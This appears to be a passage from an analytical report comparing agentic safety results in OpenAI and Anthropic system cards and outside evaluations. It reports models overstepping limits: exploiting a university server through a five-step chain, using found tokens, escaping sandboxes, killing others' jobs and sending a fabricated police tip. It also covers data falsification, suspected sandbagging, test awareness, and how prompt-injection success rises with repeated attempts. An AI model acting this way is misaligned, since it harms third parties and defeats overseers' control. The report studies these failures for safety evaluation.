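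OpenAI's honeypot had ranked Sol and Astra in the opposite order. Skill may explain part of the reversal, because completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness, and Sol may have started attacks that it couldn't finish. But skill probably doesn't explain all of it, because UK AISI found that Astra was also more prone to unsanctioned attack activity in general, including posting comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

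Help Net Security reports that Astra often tried to get approval, whereas Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A test that recorded only whether the agent asked would therefore have ranked Astra as the safest of the three models, even though it completed by far the most attacks. The automated replies told Astra to use its best judgment, which it sometimes took as approval. That instruction is a poor basis for attacking a stranger's software, even if it arguably gives an agent some discretion.

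### When the agent suspects a simulation

Evaluation awareness makes good behavior in the honeypot less convincing, but it makes bad behavior in UK AISI's simulation less alarming, because an agent that correctly believes its victims are imaginary may not attack real ones. Astra often considered that the simulation might not be real and sometimes pointed to actual errors in it. UK AISI regards such awareness as the main limitation of its results.

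However, a model can mistake a real environment for a simulated one. UK AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers declared parts of a real environment simulated and then took out-of-bounds actions. UK AISI has had such an incident itself. It ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet. Of the 19 actions it catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking safeguards disabled.

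UK AISI concluded it was "possible" that Astra would attempt the same behavior outside a simulation. It added that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block that behavior, and that sandboxing and monitoring may also be necessary.

### Apollo Research's three days of testing

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and sabotage, evaluated a near-final version of Astra in six environments. In one, the model labeled data for simulated research into the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 20,000 control runs, where the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels. When testers asked follow-up questions about the falsified data, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

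The sample is large enough that the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But Apollo judged that low rates of misbehavior in its own tests were not substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned or misaligned. Apollo had only three days for testing and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. The rate was 50.6% at maximum effort, the setting OpenAI used for its honeypot results. More runs would measure Astra's behavior more precisely but would not remove this awareness of being tested.

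Apollo couldn't compare Astra's awareness with Sol's because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop from 36% to 0.17% reflects a change in awareness.

### Reading the zero as a warning

At launch, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model." The published honeypot results can't show that Astra is the world's most aligned model, because they cover only OpenAI's models. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, accepted that the card's extensive results suggest better alignment than in earlier models. It also quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he was "very worried" that Astra deliberately underperforms on safety-related tasks it doesn't like.

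On a more pessimistic view, the zero is itself a bad sign. GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules in plain view of its testers, which made its faults easy to find. A more capable model might work out when it would be caught and behave well only then. A fall from 55% to perhaps 15% would then be more reassuring than a fall to zero, because it would look like ordinary progress in training, while a perfect score in an obvious trap may mean that the model has learned to recognize traps.

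A rate of zero in the honeypot tests doesn't show whether a model respects limits or just avoids getting caught, since either kind of model would leave the honeypot alone. But it would be odd to count the zero alone as evidence of misalignment, because successful training should also produce very low rates. Astra's other results are better evidence. A model that behaved well whenever testers were likely to be watching should not have bypassed 19% of the warnings in OpenAI's workplace tests or attacked open-source projects in UK AISI's simulation. Those failures make it less likely that Astra consistently hides bad behavior, though they don't mean it is safe.

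The results fit better with a simpler criticism, that OpenAI fixed the behaviors closest to the July incident and made less progress elsewhere. Attacks on the honeypot fell from 55.4% to zero, and obedience to the message board fell from 52% to zero, but severe flags in the simulation of ordinary coding work only halved. The Auto-review test is a partial exception, because Astra also scored zero on it without having trained on it.

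OpenAI responds that its case rests on several kinds of tests, some of them outside Astra's training distribution, rather than on any single one. It calls the improvements across these tests "some evidence of generalization" and acknowledges that the workplace tests and coding simulation still reveal failures. The published results support this position, which is much more modest than the claim in the launch announcement.

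### GPT-6.2 Astra's missing honeypot score

OpenAI gives no separate honeypot figure in its summary of the alignment results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is unclear whether the honeypot is among the tests on which the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra. This matters because GPT-6 Astra scored zero, and even a few attacks by GPT-6.2 Astra would be a departure from that score without changing the overall results much.

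Another zero would also be harder to interpret than the one in September because GPT-6.2 Astra is more aware of being evaluated. thezvi argues that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, including in ways it didn't write down, and that people should assume future Astra models will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. Two models are too few to establish that trend. If it did continue, OpenAI would learn less from each new honeypot unless it could make the test indistinguishable from ordinary work.

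## Harmful requests and prompt injection in Anthropic's computer-use tests

Anthropic first let developers use Claude to operate a computer in October 2024. Its system cards cover the risks that such an agent will carry out a user's harmful request or fall for a prompt injection. By September 2026, Anthropic's best models resisted nearly all the injection attacks in its computer-use tests, but some recent models refused fewer than five in six harmful requests. Anthropic does not appear to have published a confirmation recall figure for any model.

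Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's small, medium and large models. Fable and Mythos are two names for one top-tier model. Fable has stricter safeguards and is available to anyone, while only vetted organizations can use Mythos.

### Refusing harmful computer tasks

Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes a test of 112 harmful tasks. The agent operates a sandboxed computer through the screen or with typed commands. The tasks involve surveillance and unauthorized data collection, harmful content, or large-scale abuse. An invented example is a request to go through the social media pages of a company's employees and record each person's religion. The score is the share of tasks the agent refuses with no product safeguards running.

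| Model | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 93.75% |
| Mythos 5 | 85.71% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85.71% |
| Sonnet 5 | 84.68% |
| Haiku 5.5 | about 82.6% |

The Haiku figure comes from Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), which adds that Haiku 5.5 refused more often than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 acknowledges that the model refused malicious requests least often of the models Anthropic evaluated. If Anthropic used the same 112 tasks throughout, Opus 5.5 failed to refuse at least 17% of them, compared with 6% for its predecessor, Opus 5.

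Smaller differences in the table may not mean much. Mythos 5.1's score is equivalent to 96 refusals and Opus 5's to 105, and a gap of nine tasks is about as large as chance could produce. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the harmful work the agents completed when they didn't refuse.

The computer-use test has no harmless tasks, so it can't show whether an agent refuses too much. Anthropic's test of its coding product, Claude Code, can, because half of its 122 prompts are legitimate requests, such as analyzing the results of a security test. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious prompts and helped with 98.4% of the legitimate ones, while Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%. The two models rank in the opposite order on the computer-use test, which suggests that a model's refusal rate in one setting is a poor predictor of its rate in the other.

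Anthropic had noticed a similar problem with Opus 4.6. In pilot tests using a graphical interface, the model went along with some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's conclusion that its standard alignment training was "likely less effective in GUI settings."

Refusal rates from older cards are not comparable with those from recent ones. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a blog post about the Opus 4.6 card, lists a refusal rate of 77.68% for Haiku 4.5. By October 2026, the published figure for the same model was 58.9%. Anthropic presumably made the tasks harder or the grading stricter, so Opus 4.6's 88.34% on the older test doesn't show that it was more likely to refuse than Mythos 5.1.

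### Prompt injection in Claude for Chrome

Anthropic published its first prompt injection results for a browser product in August 2025, when it began piloting Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser. In one test, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer told Claude to delete messages for "security reasons", and Claude deleted them without asking. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them, according to Jeffrey's *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate*. Willison called the 11.2% rate "catastrophic." Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers.

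By the time of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic was reporting three injection tests that involve screens or browsers.

| Test | Scenarios | Source of the attacks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 37, including coding and other tools | contestants in public competitions | up to 15 |
| Shade, computer use | 14 | an automated attacker | 200 per scenario |
| Browser use | 110 | professional red teamers | 10 per scenario |

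Gray Swan, a security company, built Shade. An attack counts as a success if the agent follows the injected instruction. In the browser test, a program checks whether the agent did.

### How a 4.7% success rate becomes 63%

The chance of a successful attack depends heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder reports Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, at three numbers of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.953ⁿ.

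| Attempts | Attacker succeeds at least once | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The simple formula is roughly right for ten attempts, but its estimate for 100 is far too high, probably because many different attacks work on some targets while almost none work on others. Repeated attempts still made the attacker 13 times as likely to succeed.

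VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 on computer-use tasks. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so they are probably the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked.

Which rate matters depends on the attacker. Someone targeting one company's agent may need many attempts, and Anthropic points out that each attempt raises the chance of detection. A criminal who will accept any victim can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. A low average rate is less reassuring in that case, because the criminal can first test many emails on a private copy of the agent and send only the one that works.

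### Shade's attacks on computer use

Shade refines its attacks by trying them on the test scenarios themselves, an advantage real attackers rarely have. The table shows results with and without Anthropic's injection probes, which inspect what the agent reads before the agent acts on it. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
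|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5, thinking | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 1.93% | 5 of 14 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.57% | 4 of 14 | 3.29% | 5 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 4.86% | 7 of 14 | 1.04% | 4 of 14 |

Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%), a very large improvement on Opus 4.6 if the scenarios and attacker were similar. The result is less certain when counted by scenario, because attacks succeeded in two of only 14 scenarios, which is compatible with a true share of vulnerable scenarios anywhere from 2% to 43%.

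The probes made no difference to the two best results. Thinking mattered far more for Opus 5, whose attack rate was 20 times as high without it. Anthropic also discloses that Gray Swan had mislabeled some runs in earlier cards, listing Claude 5 models as working "without thinking" when they had been thinking. Those cards therefore probably overstated how safe the models were without thinking.

Anthropic's coding results show that these rates also depend on the attacker's skill. Shade's original coding attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 with thinking. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker more capable than those it expects in the real world. Anthropic reports no equivalent upgrade for computer use, so it is unclear how far Fable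 5.1's 0.07% rate would rise against a stronger attacker.

### Gray Swan's benchmark

The Gray Swan benchmark uses 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models in Gray Swan's competitions. The attacks are designed to make the agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or spend money. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5. The most resistant model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

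Fable 5.1's overall rate of 1.0% understates its vulnerability when operating a computer. The rate was 4.1% in scenarios that used a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and zero with other tools. Help Net Security reports that most of Haiku 5.5's remaining vulnerability on this benchmark was also in graphical computer use.

The benchmark changes over time. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts as 2.0%. In September, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, the same model's rate was 4.8%. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with the July figure would suggest that the success rate had halved, but on the same set of attacks it had fallen by nearly 80%.

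Comparisons between companies are even less precise, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection-specific safeguards but tested other developers' models through their public services, which may have had extra protection. Anthropic's comparison leaves out models that contestants attacked in the competitions, because the attacks fit those models' weaknesses and they tend to do worse as a result.

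### Browser attacks and auto mode

Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, a product for office work. It compared the bare model with auto mode, which combines the injection probes with a classifier that can block dangerous actions. All four models used thinking.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Attempts, auto mode | Scenarios, auto mode |
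|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

These product-level results are very good, and OpenAI did not publish comparable ones for ChatGPT agent. When Opus 5 scored zero on an earlier, 129-scenario version of the test, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the result "a big deal." Some months earlier, Anthropic's post about Opus 4.5, *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, had described injection as "far from a solved problem."

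These results still don't show that the problem is solved. Zero successes in 110 scenarios is compatible with auto mode failing in up to 2.7% of similar ones. More importantly, the red teamers developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on the newer ones. An attacker who could study auto mode would look for instructions that get past both of its layers. Anthropic warns in the card that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security," which is partly why it uses Shade for coding and computer use.

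Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code, but it doesn't report a false-alarm rate for auto mode or the probes alongside these results, so readers can't tell how often these safeguards interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI did report such a rate for Operator's injection monitor.

### When a safeguard hands the task to a weaker model

In the browser test of Fable 5.1, 20 of the 29 successful attacks worked against an older model, Opus 4.8. As a safeguard, Fable 5.1 hands the session to an older model if a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking or dangerous biology, and 11% of the attempts in this test went to Opus 4.8.

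The attack success rate was roughly 17% after a switch to Opus 4.8, compared with about 0.9% when Fable 5.1 handled the whole session. The switch may not account for the entire difference. The scenarios that triggered it may have contained harder attacks, and attacks developed against Opus 4.7 probably work well against its successor. On the Gray Swan benchmark, switching made no noticeable difference. With the stronger coding attacker, however, attacks succeeded only when Opus 4.8 answered the request. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

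Switching also affects responses to harmful requests. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with these fallbacks behaved slightly worse overall than the same model alone, because the older models answered some requests that the newer one would have refused. Testing the model alone would have missed both effects. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, still falls back to Opus 4.8 when its hacking safeguards require it, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

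### Human approval without a recall figure

Anthropic's agentic safety results for Fable 5.1 include no measure comparable to OpenAI's confirmation recall, which was 91% to 94%. The same part of Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 lists tests for malicious coding, malicious computer use, influence campaigns and prompt injection, but none for confirmations.

Anthropic does tell users when to expect a request for approval. When the Chrome pilot launched, Claude had to ask before high-risk actions such as making a purchase, publishing content or sharing sensitive data. Users could also restrict which websites it visited, and Anthropic blocked some categories by default, including financial services. But the rule doesn't show how often Claude actually asks, and Operator bought Fowler's eggs without asking despite having a similar rule.

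The injection results can't fill this gap because they cover only cases in which an attacker tries to misdirect the agent. None of Operator's five severe errors involved an attacker. In one, it sent an email to the wrong recipient, and injection probes would have found nothing suspicious on the screen. Auto mode's second layer might stop such an email, but an ordinary message to the wrong colleague doesn't look dangerous, and perhaps only the user would know it was misaddressed.

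Auto mode's second layer, which Anthropic describes as an "action approval classifier," makes some of the decisions that a confirmation gate would leave to the user. A reader would need the classifier's recall and precision to judge that arrangement. Anthropic's alignment tests include a score for bypassing human approval, on which Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5, but that score concerns agents that evade a gate rather than agents that fail to ask for approval.

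## Actions without permission in Anthropic's system cards

Many unwanted actions happen during ordinary tasks, without an attacker or a malicious request. An agent that can't finish its task may delete the wrong files, use a password without permission or get around a restriction. Anthropic covers this behavior in the alignment sections of its system cards, separately from its tests of prompt injection and misuse. The published rates of such actions fell steeply in 2026. In one test with planted temptations, the rate was 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. But in October Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models had taken unauthorized actions on real websites, including one that had scored very well on avoiding destructive actions.

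Anthropic mostly compares each model with earlier ones, so the order of release matters. The main models after Opus 4.5 were Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

### Workarounds in graphical interfaces

When it released Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings." An overly agentic model does more than its user wanted. For example, if a user asks an agent to move a meeting in a calendar that the agent can read but not edit, the agent should report that it lacks permission. An overly agentic model might instead log in with a colleague's password that it found in a note. Anthropic judged the increase too small to affect its deployment decision.

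An unofficial online guide to the cards gives related figures on reward hacking on its page *Claude Opus 4.6*. In the coding version, Anthropic also tried telling the model not to hack.

| Model | Graphical interface, neutral instructions | Coding, no instruction about hacking | Coding, told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 24% | 45% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.0% |

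The instruction prevented about one in six of Opus 4.6's coding hacks and nearly half of Mythos Preview's. In OpenAI's workplace tests, by contrast, written rules had the largest effect on the older models, though GPT-6 Astra misbehaved very little even without them.

The difference between the two Claude models may not be real. All four coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test with only 40 runs per condition. If so, the instruction reduced the hacks from 18 to 15 for Opus 4.6 and from 15 to 8 for Mythos Preview, and chance could explain either drop. A direct instruction did not stop the hacking, since Mythos Preview still hacked in one run in five. Many coding hacks harm nobody, so these figures do not measure how often the models act unsafely.

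### Destructive actions in simulated and replayed work

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has a section on "destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of user-assigned goals." One of its tests sends the agent's commands to a synthetic backend of simulated systems, so the agent can, for example, wipe a company's database without hurting anyone. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another page of the online guide, gives failure rates of 0.8% for Mythos Preview, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5.

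That is a thirtyfold improvement in about five months. In November 2025, Anthropic had described Opus 4.5 as broadly well aligned, "with low rates of undesirable behavior," but the model failed one in four of the later tests. Anthropic's description may well have been right about ordinary use, since the later tests presumably consist of situations likely to lead a model to do damage. Still, a company could not have predicted that failure rate from the summary.

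In another test, Anthropic cuts off a recorded Claude Code session partway and has the new model continue it. In the harder version, the testers also write the opening words of the model's next turn, a technique called prefilling. With prefilling, Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18–25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40–48%.

Mythos Preview's failure rate was more than 20 times as high with a prefill as in the simulated systems. Opus 4.6 failed ten times as often as Mythos Preview in the simulated systems, but only about twice as often with a prefill. Claude Code users don't normally write part of the model's output for it, but an agent several hours into a job is also continuing from earlier steps, some of which may have been mistakes. The prefill results suggest that Mythos Preview is much better at avoiding a destructive course than at abandoning one it has already started.

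Anthropic also monitored actual use and found that Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The model gave its helper agents more permissions than it should have just as rarely. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce hundreds in one job. If a job takes 200 completions and the violations are spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% would affect about 2% of jobs. The measured rate is below 0.01% by an unknown amount, and it includes only the violations that the monitor caught.

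In the summaries of later cards, Anthropic mostly describes the trend in words. It reported that reckless and destructive actions were "substantially reduced" in Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7, and that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on what it calls self-initiated risky behavior. Either description could fit a remaining rate of 10% or 0.1%.

### Incidents without a rate

Some of the most alarming material in the Mythos Preview card is anecdotal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts several incidents with earlier versions of the model. One version escaped from a restricted environment and then publicized its success on public websites. Once, the model posted internal code publicly on GitHub, which its user had not wanted. Another time, a user asked it to end a single evaluation job, and it shut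 down everyone's jobs despite explicit warnings in its instructions to be careful.

GPT-5.6 Sol had stretched a user's approval in much the same way when it removed the wrong virtual machines.

These stories can't be added to the percentages, because nobody knows how many comparable requests the model handled well. They do show how much damage one failure can do, which a failure rate leaves out. Anthropic explained that it had come to give Mythos Preview more access and less supervision than earlier models because the model was so reliable. If people let an agent do ten times as much, it can cause as much harm as before even if it fails a tenth as often.

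### Credentials left outside a weakened sandbox

Anthropic ran a much larger honeypot test for Mythos 5.2, with more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The agent could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. The bait was credentials or files outside the sandbox, and the score is the share of scenarios in which the agent used them.

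| Model | Used the bait | Approximate count in 1,800 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 702 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 378 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 92 |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 59 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 56 |

With this many scenarios, the fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be due to chance. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 differ by only about three scenarios, so they are effectively tied.

If the scenarios differ much from one another, the 3.1% rate is better evidence of how a model responds to unfamiliar temptations than GPT-6 Astra's zero on OpenAI's two planted services. It is not an estimate for everyday work, where agents usually have an honest way to finish the task and nobody has deliberately weakened the sandbox.

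In the summary of Mythos 5's system card, Anthropic ranked the model slightly behind Mythos Preview, roughly level with Opus 4.8, and ahead of every other earlier Claude model. The 39% figure is hard to reconcile with that ranking. But the ranking covers many kinds of behavior, such as honesty and cooperation with misuse, and a model can do well overall and badly on one of them. A customer whose agent will work near other people's passwords needs the separate figure.

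Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It examined the model's internal activity and concluded that the model was aware the actions were transgressive while it carried them out. If so, these failures weren't misunderstandings, and explaining the rules more clearly might not have prevented them.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.2 would publish harmful content to public package registries, from which programmers download software. In a review of the card, thezvi lists this test among the new items.

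### One sentence about asking first

Outside researchers have measured the effect of instructions more directly. Playtech's Romanian-language article *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study of about 7,500 runs with four coding products and six models. In the comparison tests, Claude Code went beyond the request 17.1% of the time when its instructions lacked a sentence about getting the user's consent, and never when they included one.

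The product around the model also had a large effect. Claude Code and its counterparts from OpenAI and Google overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, whereas OpenHands, which is built around asking for permission to continue, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. Changing the model within a single product moved the rate by as much as 15.9 percentage points. A rate in a system card therefore depends partly on the instructions and harness Anthropic used.

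A sentence about consent helps only if the agent realizes that it is about to overstep, and an agent that has settled on the wrong server has no obvious reason to ask about it. The same article covers a second study, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, in which researchers gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode 2,208 requests that left out important details. The agents violated at least one limit in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Warnings about the consequences did not make them significantly less likely to go ahead when the target was unclear.

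### When Claude suspects a test

Claude's better scores may partly reflect evaluation awareness. Mythos 5.2 and its twin Fable 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their real-world behavior harder to predict.

It is possible to work out how much awareness would be needed to explain the improvement in the sandbox test. Suppose Mythos 5.2 recognized a share *a* of the scenarios as tests and left the bait alone in all of those. Its rate in the remaining scenarios would then be

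3.1% ÷ (1 − *a*)

If *a* were 50%, the rate would be 6.2%. For the rate to match Mythos 5.1's 21%, *a* would have to be about 85%, or higher if Mythos 5.1 had also recognized some of the scenarios. Awareness could therefore be hiding a good deal of misbehavior, but it could explain the whole improvement only if Mythos 5.2 recognized the great majority of scenarios.

Written suspicion is an imperfect measure of whether a model recognizes a test, because the model may not mention it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview's internal activity to estimate that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioral tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

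Anthropic had tested the effect of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal representations associated with it and rerunning its tests. This "led to modest increases" in some forms of misaligned behavior, according to the card as quoted by thezvi in a post also called *Claude Opus 4.6*. The experiment is more informative than a count of suspicious remarks because it compares the same model with and without the awareness. It suggests that the published rates for Opus 4.6 were somewhat too low but not badly wrong. thezvi agreed that awareness wasn't spoiling the results "yet," and predicted that later Opus models would recognize tests more often and mention it less. Mythos 5.2, which belongs to a different line of models, mentioned it more.

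Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment risk is low, but lists as a limitation of this argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* adds that Anthropic considers its methods for measuring this awareness imperfect.

Suspicion of being tested can also make behavior worse. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of security incidents during its cybersecurity evaluations. It identified two recurring problems: recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

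### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases on October 9. Some involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request. It called the real-world impact minimal and the cases significantly less severe than the earlier security incidents.

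Anthropic found these actions in a review of transcripts it began in July. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, the review started with cybersecurity evaluations and later expanded to include search tests on live websites, internal use, and training.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the most technical case. Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis for which a university offered a public tool on its website.

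1. The tool returned an error.
2. Claude looked for another way to do the analysis and found a script on the server that would send back any file it requested.
3. It used the script to copy files, including the script's own code.
4. In that code it found an injection flaw, which meant that the server would run text from a visitor as a command.
5. It used the flaw to run commands on the university's server and finished the calculations there.

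Claude could have stopped after the first step and reported that the tool was broken. Looking for a second public tool would also have been fine. By the third step it was copying files that the university had probably not meant to share, and the fifth was a small break-in. No step departed far from the one before, and the goal was the same harmless calculation throughout. The flaw had the same effect as bait, although nobody had planted it.

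The other cases differ in what stood between Claude and its goal.

| What Claude did | Model | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a real government form | an unreleased research model | The practice copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident |
| Submitted forms that it should only have filled in | Haiku 4.5 | An instruction to stop before the final submission |
| Took access tokens from a property map's settings file and queried its server | Mythos 5 | A fee for the data |
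| Used a token from a public dashboard to query a state agency's database | Mythos 5 | A fee for the data |
| Accepted a website's data terms through another application on the site | Mythos 5 | A requirement to agree to the terms |
| Used free services that shorten web addresses | Opus 5, Mythos 5 and others | A length limit in Claude's own web tool |

Anthropic attributes most of Claude's actions without permission to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task as given. Many cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, as OpenAI's Hugging Face incident did.

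Some of these incidents are more troubling than others. The state agency's dashboard gives every visitor the same token, and a programmer who used it to avoid a fee might not consider that breaking in. The shortened addresses are more serious than they look, because Anthropic had set the length limit partly to protect Claude from prompt injection attacks, and Claude was disabling that protection.

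Haiku 4.5's form submissions are a different type of failure. It had a clear instruction to stop before the final step, but several times it submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. An agent can accept a rule and still break it by misjudging which click is the last one, and the same misjudgment would defeat a confirmation gate.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

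The case that drew the most attention also involved Haiku 4.5. On July 18 the model was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a police page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Claude filled in and submitted the tip form. Ghaffary quotes the tip in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The page did not describe a suspect. Claude left the optional fields for a name and contact details blank.

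Claude's instructions prohibited steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic concluded that Claude seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but said that further analysis might change this view.

That reading is plausible, and it shifts much of the responsibility to the people who designed the exercise. They let a model practice on live pages without forbidding the action most likely to affect strangers. The case is closer to a missed confirmation than to persistence, since nothing had blocked Claude. A policy like Operator's would have required approval for a police tip, because a tip has effects outside the task. But the exercise was automated and no user was there to approve anything, so such a policy would have helped only if the agent had treated the lack of an answer as a no.

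The police department's filters marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center. The department found no sign of unauthorized access to its systems. It still objected to an AI system presenting invented information as though it came from someone who knew about a killing, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable."

Anthropic found the submission on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. ITmedia reports that the company notified the police ten days later, on October 8, after a technical review. Most of the delay therefore came before Anthropic noticed the tip. With a less effective spam filter, detectives could have been dealing with a fabricated witness for more than two months before anyone at Anthropic knew.

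An earlier search, described at the end of August in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, used automated checks to look for sandbox escapes and badly configured sandboxes in transcripts from recent evaluations of pre-release models. It was not designed to find a case like Haiku 4.5's, because Haiku 4.5 was an older model that customers had been using since 2025, and it reached the police site without escaping a sandbox.

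### Anthropic's response

Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring reliably catch this behavior. The cutoff had previously applied only to cybersecurity and some other high-risk evaluations. The company also dropped some public benchmarks, moved others offline, and restricted what Claude can do with its web tools. Search Engine Journal notes that the report announced no changes to web access in customer products.

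Anthropic has added automatic safeguards to most evaluations and most internal use of agents based on its frontier models. When it tested them on the reported cases, they blocked every one. This check is necessary but weak, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. OpenAI's injection monitor for Operator, for example, did much worse when first tested on new attacks.

The changes to training may matter more in the long run. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions, and is extending its alignment training beyond coding to web search and computer use. A model rewarded in training for getting past obstacles will probably try the same on a university's server, and a filter that blocks the attempt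 doesn't remove the tendency.

On the day of the disclosure, Ghaffary reports, Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. For the earlier, more serious incidents, Anthropic had already given METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks.

### Whether earlier cards had signaled this

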